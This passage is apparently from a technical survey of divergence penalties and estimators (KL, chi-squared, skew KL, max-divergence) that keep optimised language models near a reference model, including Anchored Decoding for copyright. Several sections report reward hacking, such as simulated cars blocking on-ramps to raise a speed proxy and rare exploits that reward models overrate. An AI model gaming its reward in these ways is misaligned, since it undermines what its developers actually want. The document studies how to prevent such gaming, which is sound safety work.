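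With β = 0.05 and this mistaken reward, DPO gives the useless rare answer 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and the decent answer 99.4%. Both calculations assume that training finds the exact optimum. DPO's best coefficient here, about 0.14, raises its probability of giving the decent answer to 94%, still below χPO's 99.4%. At β = 0.05, DPO also lowers the probability of both common answers, which are the only ones in the data. The decent answer falls from 50% to 4%. Other researchers have reported a similar fall in the probability of preferred answers in real DPO training.

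χPO can also give a certificate when rewards are bounded. If they lie within a range of width R, no density ratio in the optimal policy exceeds 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the limit is e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. A one-in-a-billion answer therefore stays below 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ under χPO, provided that training comes close to the optimum.

The same limit can stop the policy from learning. Suppose a correct answer has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty lets the correct answer reach 96%, while χPO raises it to only 0.9%. To reach 50% under χPO, the developer would have to reduce β to about 0.002, which would raise the limit on every density ratio to about 507.

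### Chi-squared and KL with tuned coefficients

Huang and colleagues support χPO mainly with theory. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments, tuning the coefficient separately for each penalty.

They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In their traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under normal driving. When optimised for average speed, the automated cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway fast while other drivers waited indefinitely.

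Their theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. With both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy, and a correlation of c,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − c²) × chi-squared)]

If c is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation with a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4 instead, the lower limit is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen. The training objective in the experiments therefore subtracts a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

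The divergence in the theorem covers every situation the policy reaches as well as its actions. A penalty on actions alone can miss a gradual change. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, the divergence over actions alone is equivalent to the one in the theorem.

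The table gives the median true reward over five runs with each penalty's best coefficient. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | Chi-squared, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
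| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | equivalent | equivalent |

For the language model, both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. Average reward rose above the reference policy's by 0.57 with chi-squared and 0.44 with KL. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. This is some evidence that chi-squared is more reliable, but it doesn't establish a large advantage in average reward.

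In the other environments, including situations in the divergence usually mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In glucose control, for example, including situations improved the KL result from −73.4 to −48.9, and switching to chi-squared added only 1.3 more. The gridworld was the exception, where chi-squared did much better than KL. Penalties on situations alone gave mixed results, and KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

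Laidlaw and colleagues also report that chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients. This may be its main practical advantage, because they chose the best coefficient using true reward, which a developer normally cannot measure.

The language model's "true" reward was a larger reward model. The researchers did not train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. Zhang and colleagues' gold rewards also came from reward models, so they could contain similar errors.

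### The case for a weaker penalty

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-RFT*, argue that the KL penalty is already too harsh on tokens that the reference model finds unlikely. They believe such tokens can begin new and better lines of reasoning. Their penalty compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference model:

skew KL = KL(P || 0.8P + 0.2Q)

The ratio inside the logarithm cannot exceed 1/0.8, so the skew KL divergence is at most ln 1.25, or 0.22 nats, at each token. Raising a token's probability from one in a billion to nearly 1 gives a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. With the paper's coefficient of 0.04, the penalty at that token is 0.83 under KL and 0.009 under skew KL.

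Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. They counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. They also tested reliability on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and SelfAware, which includes questions that have no answer. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives the results for the smaller model trained with GRPO.

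| Training | MATH | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| No penalty | 61.0% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| KL | 51.0% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| Skew KL | 60.0% | 46.5% | 35.5% | 0.132 |

The KL penalty halved the gain on MATH but prevented most of the damage elsewhere. Skew KL retained nearly all of the gain with only slightly more damage. The larger model improved from 49.8% to 72.4% without a penalty, to 60.2% with KL and to 69.9% with skew KL. Two related training algorithms gave similar patterns.

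The KL penalty also protected existing abilities when the researchers trained the smaller model only by making incorrect solutions less likely. Its MATH accuracy fell from 41% to 29% without a penalty, but only to 40% with KL.

In these experiments, KL with a coefficient of 0.04 slowed learning, but a smaller coefficient might have removed much of the problem. Because KL is convex in its second argument, this skew KL is never more than a fifth of ordinary KL. A skew penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 is therefore never larger than a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.008. Li and colleagues compared the two at 0.04, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the difference came from the skew penalty's shape and how much from its smaller size. The tables also don't report variation across repeated runs.

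Skew KL offers almost no protection against a rare output. A policy can always produce that output and have a divergence of only 0.22 nats, so any budget above this level excludes no policy.

Li and colleagues describe their penalty as strict about reductions in probability. Its slope becomes infinite as a token's probability approaches zero, but the total penalty for removing a rare token is tiny. For a token with a base probability of one in 10,000, the skew KL is about 0.00002 nats, a fifth of the KL figure. The experiments suggest that skew KL preserves common abilities, but a rare safeguard could disappear with almost no penalty.

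### Useful and harmful rare outputs

The results differ partly because the rewards differed. A weaker penalty helped in Li and colleagues' experiments. They could check the final answer to each mathematics problem, so an unlikely token that led to high reward had usually contributed to a correct solution. In Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, unlikely outputs with high rewards were often nonsense, and a stronger penalty appears to have helped.

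Skew KL relaxes the penalty on a token when training consistently rewards it and the policy becomes confident in it. But the tokens in a reliable exploit also meet both conditions, so skew KL relaxes the penalty on them too.

A calculation shows when the choice of penalty matters. Suppose that a correct answer has a base probability of 0.1% and a reward of 1, ordinary answers have a reward of 0, and an exploit has a base probability of one in a billion. Each penalty's coefficient is set so that the correct answer would reach 50% if the exploit took none of the probability. The coefficients are about 0.145 for KL and 0.002 for χPO's combined penalty. The table gives the exploit's probability under each optimal policy.

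| Exploit's reward | KL | Chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 33% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

When the exploit and the correct answer have the same reward, optimising with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty makes both about 500 times more likely, so chi-squared has no advantage. If the exploit has a higher reward, chi-squared suppresses it more than KL does, and the benefit grows quickly with the difference. If the exploit has a lower reward, KL suppresses it more. Tail-sensitive penalties such as chi-squared are therefore most useful against exploits that the reward model scores far above correct answers.

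Better information about the reward would help in either case. In Huang and colleagues' example, the method cannot identify the excellent rare answer because neither rare answer appears in the data. χPO therefore stays close to the common answers and avoids both rare ones, including the excellent one. Collecting judgements on the policy's new outputs during training could distinguish the two rare answers, although Huang and colleagues point out that this is costly.

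A max-divergence budget can still separate outputs by how rare they are, but one that allows a thousandfold increase in probability would also block a useful skill with a base probability of one in a billion. Short runs would seldom discover such a skill directly. Zhang and colleagues' runs used 1,500 steps and an effective batch size of 8, so each sampled at most about 48,000 completions, even if the batch size counts prompts with four completions each.

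Longer training may reach such skills gradually. A policy can first learn to begin a solution in an unusual way, then learn a second step that becomes common only after that beginning, and so on. Three successive thousandfold increases can make a one-in-a-billion solution reliable without training having to find anything extremely rare at any single stage. A thousandfold limit relative to the original model would stop this process after the first increase, whether it was leading to a new method of proof or to an exploit.

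## Where estimates from samples fail

A limit relative to the original model is only useful if the developer knows how far the optimised model has moved from it. Nobody can add up density ratios over every possible text, so developers usually estimate the divergence from a sample of outputs. This works poorly for rare outputs because they are often absent from the sample.

In the million-fold example, the policy produces a one-in-a-billion event once in 1,000 outputs. Suppose a developer draws 500 outputs from this policy, computes each one's density ratio, and puts the ratios into the divergence formulas. For max-divergence, the developer takes the largest log ratio in the sample. The table shows the results in nats.

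| Hits in 500 samples | Chance | KL | Order 2 | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.027 | 7.6 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.054 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| True value | | 0.0128 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The estimates of all three divergences will most likely be zero. A developer who put zero into any of the certificates would conclude that the event still had a probability of one in a billion, which is a million times too low. The developer would see no sign of the error in the sample, because all 500 log ratios are the same, which makes the usual standard error zero. Estimating the KL divergence to within 10% would take about 116,000 samples.

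### Why higher orders are harder

An output with probability p under the policy and density ratio ρ contributes p·ln ρ to the KL divergence, but p·ρ to the average inside the order-2 Rényi divergence. If an event's probability has risen from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶, it adds about 0.00003 nats of KL, so missing it hardly affects a KL estimate. The same event produces an order-2 divergence of 13.8 nats, but a sample of 500 outputs has only a 0.05% chance of containing it.

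The problem also arises when no single event stands out. Suppose that the log ratio of a whole reply is normally distributed under the policy and that the KL divergence is 10 nats. The reference model's probabilities must sum to 1, so the standard deviation must be about 4.5 nats. With 500 samples, the standard error of the KL estimate is only 0.2 nats. The order-2 divergence is 20 nats, but half of the average that defines it comes from replies with log ratios above 30 nats, which are about one in 260,000. An estimate from 500 samples would usually be a few nats too low. At order 3, half of the corresponding average comes from about one reply in 5 × 10¹⁸.

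Max-divergence is the extreme case because it depends only on the largest density ratio. In the table, one hit gives its exact value, but the sample can't show that no larger ratio exists. For example, a policy could produce an output with probability 10⁻⁸ that the reference model produces with probability 10⁻³⁰. The max-divergence would then be at least 50.7 nats, but a million samples from the policy would miss the output 99% of the time. For any sample size, an output can be rare enough to be missed and still have an arbitrarily large density ratio, so no finite sample puts an upper limit on the largest ratio.

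### Three ways to estimate KL

The plain estimator is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over outputs y sampled from the policy. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true KL divergence. A single estimate can be negative, even though the true KL divergence is always at least zero.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post whose formulas many training libraries now use, starts from a different estimator, half the squared log ratio. This can't be negative and is accurate when the two models are close. In the million-fold example, however, it averages 0.095 nats, seven times the true value. The post then shows how to remove the bias while keeping the noise low. Writing r for Q(y)/P(y), the improved estimator averages

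r − 1 − ln r

The term −ln r is the plain log ratio. Adding r − 1 leaves its average unchanged, because the average of r under the policy is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1. The result is never negative, since ln r is at most r − 1. The added term also tends to be high when the log ratio is low, which can cancel some of the noise.

When the sample misses the event in the million-fold example, Schulman's version gives 0.0000005 nats and the plain estimator gives −0.001. KL divergence can't be negative, so the plain estimate at least hints that something is missing, but the hint is weak. If the log ratios of ordinary outputs had a standard deviation of only 1 nat, the standard error with 500 samples would be 0.045 nats, 45 times the size of the negative estimate.

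Schulman's version has a weakness of its own when training makes a common output rare. If the reference model gives an answer 10% of the time and the policy gives it one time in a million, the ratio r is 100,000. A sample of 4,000 outputs has a 0.4% chance of containing this answer, and a single appearance adds 25 nats to the estimate. If the answer doesn't appear, the estimate is about 0.1 nats too low.

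Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a third estimator, which uses the chain rule. It also samples outputs from the policy, but at each position it replaces the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions:

sum over all tokens v of P(v|prefix) × ln(P(v|prefix)/Q(v|prefix))

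It then adds these values along the output and averages over outputs. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellisation, after a theorem that implies that replacing part of a random estimate with its exact conditional average never increases the variance. The estimate is unbiased and never negative. The method takes little extra computation because a language model already computes a probability for every possible token.

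### Testing the estimators on GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The reference model was a version trained on film reviews, and the policy was the same model after preference training towards positive reviews. They used the first few words of 512 reviews as prompts and drew 4,000 outputs from the policy for each prompt. The table gives the estimated KL divergence averaged over prompts, with its standard deviation.

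| Estimator | One sample per prompt | Ten samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwellised | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

Rao–Blackwellisation reduced the standard deviation by about a third, so the same precision takes roughly half as many samples. Schulman's version was sixteen times noisier than the plain average. Amini and colleagues trace this to negative reviews, which the reference model often wrote and the policy almost never did. When they tuned the size of Schulman's extra term to minimise the noise, the result only matched the plain average.

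Schulman's version is unbiased in theory, yet its average was 0.48 nats too low. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability, but outputs missing from the samples seem at least as likely a cause. The two estimators differ only by the average of r − 1, so r must have averaged about 0.52 in the samples instead of 1. One would expect this if the samples contained almost none of the reviews that make up about half of the reference model's output.

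The exact token sum accounts for unsampled tokens only at prefixes that appear in the samples, so it helps with some rare events and not with others. Suppose the event in the million-fold example depends entirely on the first token. Every sample starts from the same prompt, so a single sample gives the exact KL divergence, 0.0128 nats, whether or not it contains the event. The estimator is less reliable for the two models that open a reply with the same unusual phrase once in 1,000 outputs and differ only in what follows. The exact token sum is zero for every output without that phrase, so with 500 samples the estimated KL divergence is exactly zero 61% of the time, again with a standard error of zero.

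Its advantage is also specific to KL, since higher-order divergences don't split into averages over tokens. Rare prefixes with large ratios would still dominate an order-2 estimate.

### Errors in the training gradient

During training, the gradient of the KL divergence matters more than its value, because the gradient determines how each update changes the parameters. An estimator can have the right average value and still produce the wrong gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues test how much this problem matters in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), and credit Tang and Munos, among others, with identifying it earlier that year.

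Training code can subtract a sampled penalty from the reward, so that the update makes sampled outputs with high log ratios less likely, or it can add the penalty to the loss and differentiate it directly. Direct differentiation leaves out the effect of the parameters on which outputs the policy produces.

Differentiating the plain estimator, ln P(y) − ln Q(y), with the sampled outputs held fixed adds noise to training and doesn't, on average, pull the policy P towards the reference model Q. Q doesn't change during training, so the derivative is just that of ln P(y). Its average under the policy is zero because probabilities always sum to 1.

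When Schulman's estimator is used in the loss, a choice GRPO made popular, its average gradient at each position is that of KL(Q||P), where Q is the reference model, instead of KL(P||Q). This matters for rare outputs because KL(Q||P) increases very little when a rare output becomes common. If a token's probability has risen from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, direct calculation shows that the slope of KL(P||Q) against that probability is 13.8, while the slope of KL(Q||P) is 1.0. If the token had started at 10⁻¹⁸, the first slope would be 34.5 and the second would still be 1.0.

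The two penalties therefore have very different optimal policies. Suppose a single token decides the reward. Under KL(P||Q), a one-in-a-million token reaches a probability of one half once its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 13.8β. Under KL(Q||P), a gap of 2β is enough, however rare the token was. A developer who reads "KL penalty" in the description of a GRPO run could easily overestimate how strongly it limits a rare exploit.

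Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with both estimators in both places, using coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero on average, unstable at several coefficients |
| Schulman's | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Gradient of KL(Q‖P) at each token, stable training |

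The stable choice with the correct gradient gave better models than the other stable choice. With a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on three science tests outside the training domain than it did with Schulman's version in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These are averages over ordinary test questions, so they don't measure rare outputs.

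The squared log ratio has the opposite fault to the plain estimator. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that its value is wrong, but that differentiating it in the loss gives the correct gradient for the KL at each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches the same result and takes the reported value from Schulman's version and the gradient from the squared one. The stability of Schulman's version in the loss seems to depend on the type of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that, in models that fill in a text over several passes, Schulman's version caused gradient spikes and only the squared version trained well.

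All of these results assume that the samples come from the current policy, but large training runs often use samples from a slightly older version to save time. Shah and colleagues point out that none of their four combinations then gives the correct gradient. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the squared version becomes biased too, though usually less so. The reported value is also affected. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's documentation for one implementation of Schulman's version, the result for tokens from any source other than the current policy is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

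Less noisy gradients help balance reward against drift. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain gradient estimator and 18 with a Rao–Blackwellised one. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence, 76% came from the Rao–Blackwellised runs. But even a correct and precise gradient is computed from sampled outputs, so if a run never visits the prefixes that lead to a rare event, the penalty doesn't act on that event directly.

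### How many draws from the reference model?

A developer could try to avoid these problems with importance sampling, which estimates averages under the policy by sampling from the reference model and weighting each output by its density ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that this method needs roughly e^K draws, where K is KL(P||Q), provided that the log ratio stays close to its average under the policy. For a policy 20 nats from the reference model, that is about 485 million draws.

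In the million-fold example, e^K is about 1.01, so a handful of draws is enough to estimate an average such as the share of polite replies, where missing the event causes an error of only 0.001. A handful is too few to estimate the event's probability, because that probability is itself only 0.001. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate theorem for this case, which replaces the policy with the policy restricted to the event. The KL divergence of that restricted policy from the reference model is at least ln(1/q), so the required number of draws is at least about 1/q, which is a billion here.

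Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, find the exact condition for the estimate to converge. It requires the expected number of hits among the draws to grow without limit, since otherwise there is always some chance of drawing none and estimating zero. They also prove that when an event is much rarer under the sampling distribution than under the target, importance sampling can fail at a sample size where sampling directly from the target succeeds. This applies to events that training has made far more common. In the million-fold example, a million outputs from the policy contain about 1,000 hits, while a million from the reference model contain none 99.9% of the time.

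The usual convergence check doesn't reveal the failure. Practitioners estimate the variance of the result from the same draws and stop once it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which this test very probably passes, whatever the two distributions are. The sample sizes in the proof can be huge, up to 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, but the problem also appeared in a small simulation. The reference distribution was 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target was 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. As the number of draws rose to a million, the estimated error stayed fairly small and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

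They propose a better check, which is the largest density ratio's share of the sum of all ratios in the sample. A large share means that the estimate depends on one draw. They also give a case where this check fails. The reference model picks one of a million outputs at random, while the policy produces one particular output half the time and otherwise behaves much as before. A sample of 10,000 draws from the reference model misses that output 99% of the time. All the ratios in the sample are then one half, and the largest is only 1/10,000 of the sum. A careful developer would notice this failure because the ratios should average 1, but in the million-fold example they would average 0.999, which is easy to miss.

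### Lower limits are easier than upper limits

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on lower bounds for KL(P||Q) that are computed with full knowledge of P but only N samples from Q. If such a bound holds with high confidence for every P and Q, it almost never exceeds ln N, which is 6.2 nats for 500 samples and 13.8 for a million.

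The proof compares Q with a mixture that draws from P once in N times and otherwise from Q. The KL divergence from P to this mixture is at most ln N. At least a quarter of the time, N samples from the mixture contain none that came from P, so they look exactly like samples from Q. A method that has to be right about the mixture therefore cannot report more than ln N for Q. McAllester and Stratos use this to correct an earlier paper's claim that a neural estimator needs far fewer samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions. An outside tester who can read a model's outputs but not its probabilities is in this position.

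A developer is better placed, because they can compute the probability of any text under the reference model. This makes large KL divergences easy to detect. If 500 outputs from the policy all have log ratios near 20 nats, the KL divergence is large, and outputs missing from the sample can't lower it much. Beh and colleagues prove that negative log ratios can lower the average by at most 1 nat in total.

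Outputs missing from the sample can lower the true KL divergence by only a limited amount, but they can raise it by any amount if the reference model gives them low enough probability. A high estimate is therefore reasonable evidence that a policy has moved far from the reference model, while a low estimate is much weaker evidence that it has stayed close. A certificate requires an upper limit on the divergence, so it depends on the weaker evidence.

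### Estimated divergence against direct counting

A simpler way to use the same samples is to check each one for the event. If the event has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ. At p = 3/N this is about e⁻³, or 5%. If no sample contains the event, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which is 0.6% for 500 samples. The rule does not use q, the density ratios or any assumption about the policy.

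A divergence estimated from the same N samples can also miss an extra 1/N of probability on the event E. Suppose a method reports an upper limit on some divergence that is correct at least 95% of the time for every policy. Now consider an altered policy that moves probability 1/N from some other outputs to E and leaves the rest unchanged. About 37% of the time, N samples from the altered policy contain none of the affected outputs. The actual policy could then have produced the same texts with the same probabilities, so the method cannot distinguish the two policies.

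Since the method can be wrong about the altered policy at most 5% of the time, it must report a limit large enough to cover that policy in at least 86% of these indistinguishable cases. Any certificate computed from such a limit must also hold for the altered policy, under which E has probability at least 1/N, so the certificate is at least 1/N. The argument is the same for KL, every Rényi order and max-divergence. An estimated divergence could therefore improve on the 3/N rule by a factor of about three at best.

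In practice, a bound based on an estimated divergence is far looser than one from counting, because the upper limit on the divergence has to allow for every output the sample might have missed, not only for E. Kwa and colleagues found a token string with a probability of e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama 2-chat. After 500 samples without this string, the policy might still produce it once in 500 outputs. This alone would give a KL divergence of about 2.7 nats, so a valid upper limit usually has to be at least that high. For an event with q = 10⁻⁹, the certificate then limits the policy's probability to 15%, compared with 0.6% from counting. At order 2, the string gives a divergence of about 1,328 nats, and the certificate excludes nothing. If the reference model's probabilities had no lower limit, no sample could support a finite upper limit on KL.

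The argument has one gap, because it assumes that the method uses only the sampled outputs and their probabilities, while the exact token sum also uses the probabilities of tokens that the policy did not choose. If the event depends only on the first token, the policy's next-token distribution gives p exactly without sampling, which counting cannot do. But the developer then has no need for a divergence. The argument still applies to events that occur only after prefixes that appear in no sample.

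Counting also works only for events that someone has named and can recognise in an output. The same sample can be used to test for many events. To be 95% confident about 1,000 events at once, a tester can require 99.995% confidence for each, which raises the upper limit on each event's probability from 3/N to 9.9/N. No such correction covers a failure that nobody thought of, or one that reviewers would not recognise, such as a subtle flaw in generated code.

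### What a known divergence is worth

A divergence limit that holds applies to every event, including those the developer hasn't thought of. Under best-of-16, for example, no event can be more than sixteen times as likely as under the base model, and no amount of testing could establish this.

For a single named event, we can measure how useful such a limit is by the number of samples without the event that would support the same conclusion. The table gives this number for an event with q = 10⁻⁹ and a known limit of 1 nat.

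| Divergence known to be at most 1 nat | Limit on p | Equivalent number of samples without a hit |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 5.9% | about 50 |
| Order 2 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | about 72,000 |
| Max-divergence | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | about 1.1 billion |

A nat of max-divergence allows much less learning than a nat of KL, so the rows don't describe equally useful policies. Still, in the first row, an afternoon of testing protects better against a known rare event than a guaranteed KL limit of 1 nat, so that limit is useful mainly for events nobody has thought to test for.

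For those events, the KL and order-2 limits still depend on q. A developer can say that every event with probability below one in a billion under the reference model has probability below 5.9% under the policy, but not whether a particular unforeseen failure is that rare. A max-divergence limit is informative even when q is unknown. No sample can establish this limit, so a developer who wants it has to build it into how the policy produces outputs.

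## Bounding a rare output without estimating a divergence

A system that generates text can enforce a divergence budget as it writes. If it runs the reference model alongside the policy, it can exactly calculate the divergence between their next-token distributions at each position and adjust the probabilities before it picks a token. It needs no information about texts it never writes, because it would have applied the same limit to them.

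### Near access-freeness

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use this approach to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. They combine a risky model, trained on data that may include such books, with a safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The safe model is the reference model Q, and the combined system is the policy P.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak introduced the guarantee behind the method in 2023 and called it near access-freeness. A system has this property with budget K if

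D(P||Q) ≤ K for every prompt and every output length up to a fixed maximum

where D can be the KL divergence, the max-divergence or another measure. A model that has never seen a novel would reproduce a page of it only by an extraordinary coincidence, and the budget limits how much more likely the combined system can make that coincidence. Because the definition covers every prompt, it is much stronger than a KL penalty averaged over training prompts.

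The same method could keep an optimised model close to the original one. He et al. suggest using it wherever a capable model has to stay near a trusted one. The basic method requires both models to share a vocabulary, as an optimised model and its original do. For copyright, He et al. had to train a new safe model, TinyComma 1.8B, to match the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, and they wrote a slower byte-by-byte version for models that don't match. Using the method with an optimised model and its original would slow generation more, however. TinyComma is so small that adding it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama made generation only about 1.1 times slower. A competing method that runs the large model twice per token was twice as slow, and an original model of the same size as the optimised one would probably slow generation by a similar amount.

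### How Anchored Decoding spends a KL budget

At each position, Anchored Decoding considers all next-token distributions within k nats of the safe model's, and picks the one closest to the risky model's. In both cases it measures distance by KL, with the new distribution first. Lagrange's method turns this into minimising

KL(new||risky) + λ · KL(new||safe)

where λ is the price of moving away from the safe model. Setting the derivative to zero makes the logarithm of each new probability a weighted average of the two models' logarithms, plus a constant. The result is a geometric mixture:

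new probability of token v ∝ safe(v)^w × risky(v)^(1−w), with w = λ/(1 + λ)

A short numerical search finds the weight w that uses exactly k nats. If the risky model is already within the limit, w is zero and the system uses that model unchanged.

Suppose the risky model has memorised a passage and gives its next token a probability of 99%, while the safe model gives it 1%. The two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. With k = 0.1 nats, the mixture puts a weight of just over three quarters on the safe model and gives the memorised token a probability of 8%. If the next 50 tokens are all like this, the risky model writes the whole passage with a probability of about 60%, compared with about 10⁻⁵⁵ for the mixture.

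The per-token limits add up by the chain rule. If the divergence at position t is at most k_t after every possible prefix, the per-token divergences sum to at most k₁ + k₂ + … + k_T on every text. The KL divergence of the whole text is the average of this sum over texts, so it has the same bound.

A fixed limit at every token wastes much of the budget, since the two models often agree. Anchored Decoding therefore saves what it doesn't spend. At token t, the allowance is

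k_t = t · k − (nats spent so far) − (prefix debt), or zero if this is negative

The system can never exceed its allowance, so it uses at most t · k nats over the first t tokens. If the models agree on the first 100 tokens, the system has 10.1 nats available for the next one. Giving a memorised word the risky model's full 99% probability uses 4.5 nats, so the system could do this twice before it had to move back towards the safe model.

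The prefix debt is a deduction for prompts that the risky model seems to have memorised. For each prompt token, the system computes the log of the ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, then averages the five largest positive values. With k = 0.1, a debt of 5 nats means the first 50 tokens come from the safe model alone. He et al. added this rule because they found that copying usually starts early in a continuation.

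This accounting keeps the sum of per-token divergences within the budget on every text the system writes, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average. In the earlier example, the policy and the reference model both open a reply with the same unusual phrase once in 1,000 outputs, and the reference model then writes a harmful continuation with a probability of one in a million. An average KL limit of 1 nat would let the policy write the harmful continuation every time it reached the phrase, since this adds only 0.0138 nats to the average. If the system enforces a total of 1 nat on every text, the probability of the continuation after the phrase is at most 9.5%. The stricter accounting makes no difference if the harmful event depends entirely on the first token.

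### Clipping each token's probability

The max-divergence version replaces the geometric mixture with a ceiling on each token:

new probability of token v = the smaller of c · risky(v) and eᵏ · safe(v)

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that the ceiling removes from some tokens goes to those still below it. As with KL, the limits add up over a whole text, and the same banking rule works.

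With k = 0.1, no token can be more than 10.5% more likely than under the safe model. The memorised word therefore gets 1.1%, compared with 8% under the KL version. The probability of the 50-token passage is at most 148 times what it is under the safe model, or about 10⁻⁹⁸. The ceiling also affects harmless disagreements. If the safe model gives a word 40% and the risky model gives it 60%, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.08 nats. The KL version would then keep the word at 60%, while clipping reduces it to 44%.

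He et al. compared the two versions on Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma over a range of budgets. Clipping gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. They don't explain the difference, though they acknowledge that their limits may suppress rare facts as well as protected text. One plausible reason is that a name or date to which only the risky model gives a high probability looks like a memorised word, and the ceiling suppresses such words more strongly.

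They kept KL as the main version because they consider a worst-case limit too strict for copyright, where courts ask whether two works are substantially similar overall. This argument is weaker for an agent that might delete a user's files, because a single rare command can do all the damage.

In the main tests, the researchers measured copying on excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright. A method met their standard for high protection if it closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. Among the settings that met this standard, Anchored Decoding's best results with this pair of models were 53% of factual claims supported and a fluency score of 4.02 out of 5. The strongest competing method reached 44% and 3.77, and the safe model alone reached 9% and 3.0. Banking also gave a better trade-off than setting a fixed limit per token or following the risky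 model until the budget ran out.

### A certain bound can still be too loose

These budgets allow much larger increases in probability than their size suggests. A limit of 0.05 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 400 tokens. Under max-divergence, the probability of an event can then grow by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸. The table gives the exact limits for events of different rarity. Its last row is for a particular 200-token passage in which the safe model gives each token a probability of 5%.

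| Probability under the safe model | Limit with 20 nats of KL | Limit with 20 nats of max-divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 97% | 49% |
| 10⁻¹² | 74% | 0.05% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 45% | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 6 × 10⁻²⁶¹ | 3.4% | 3 × 10⁻²⁵² |

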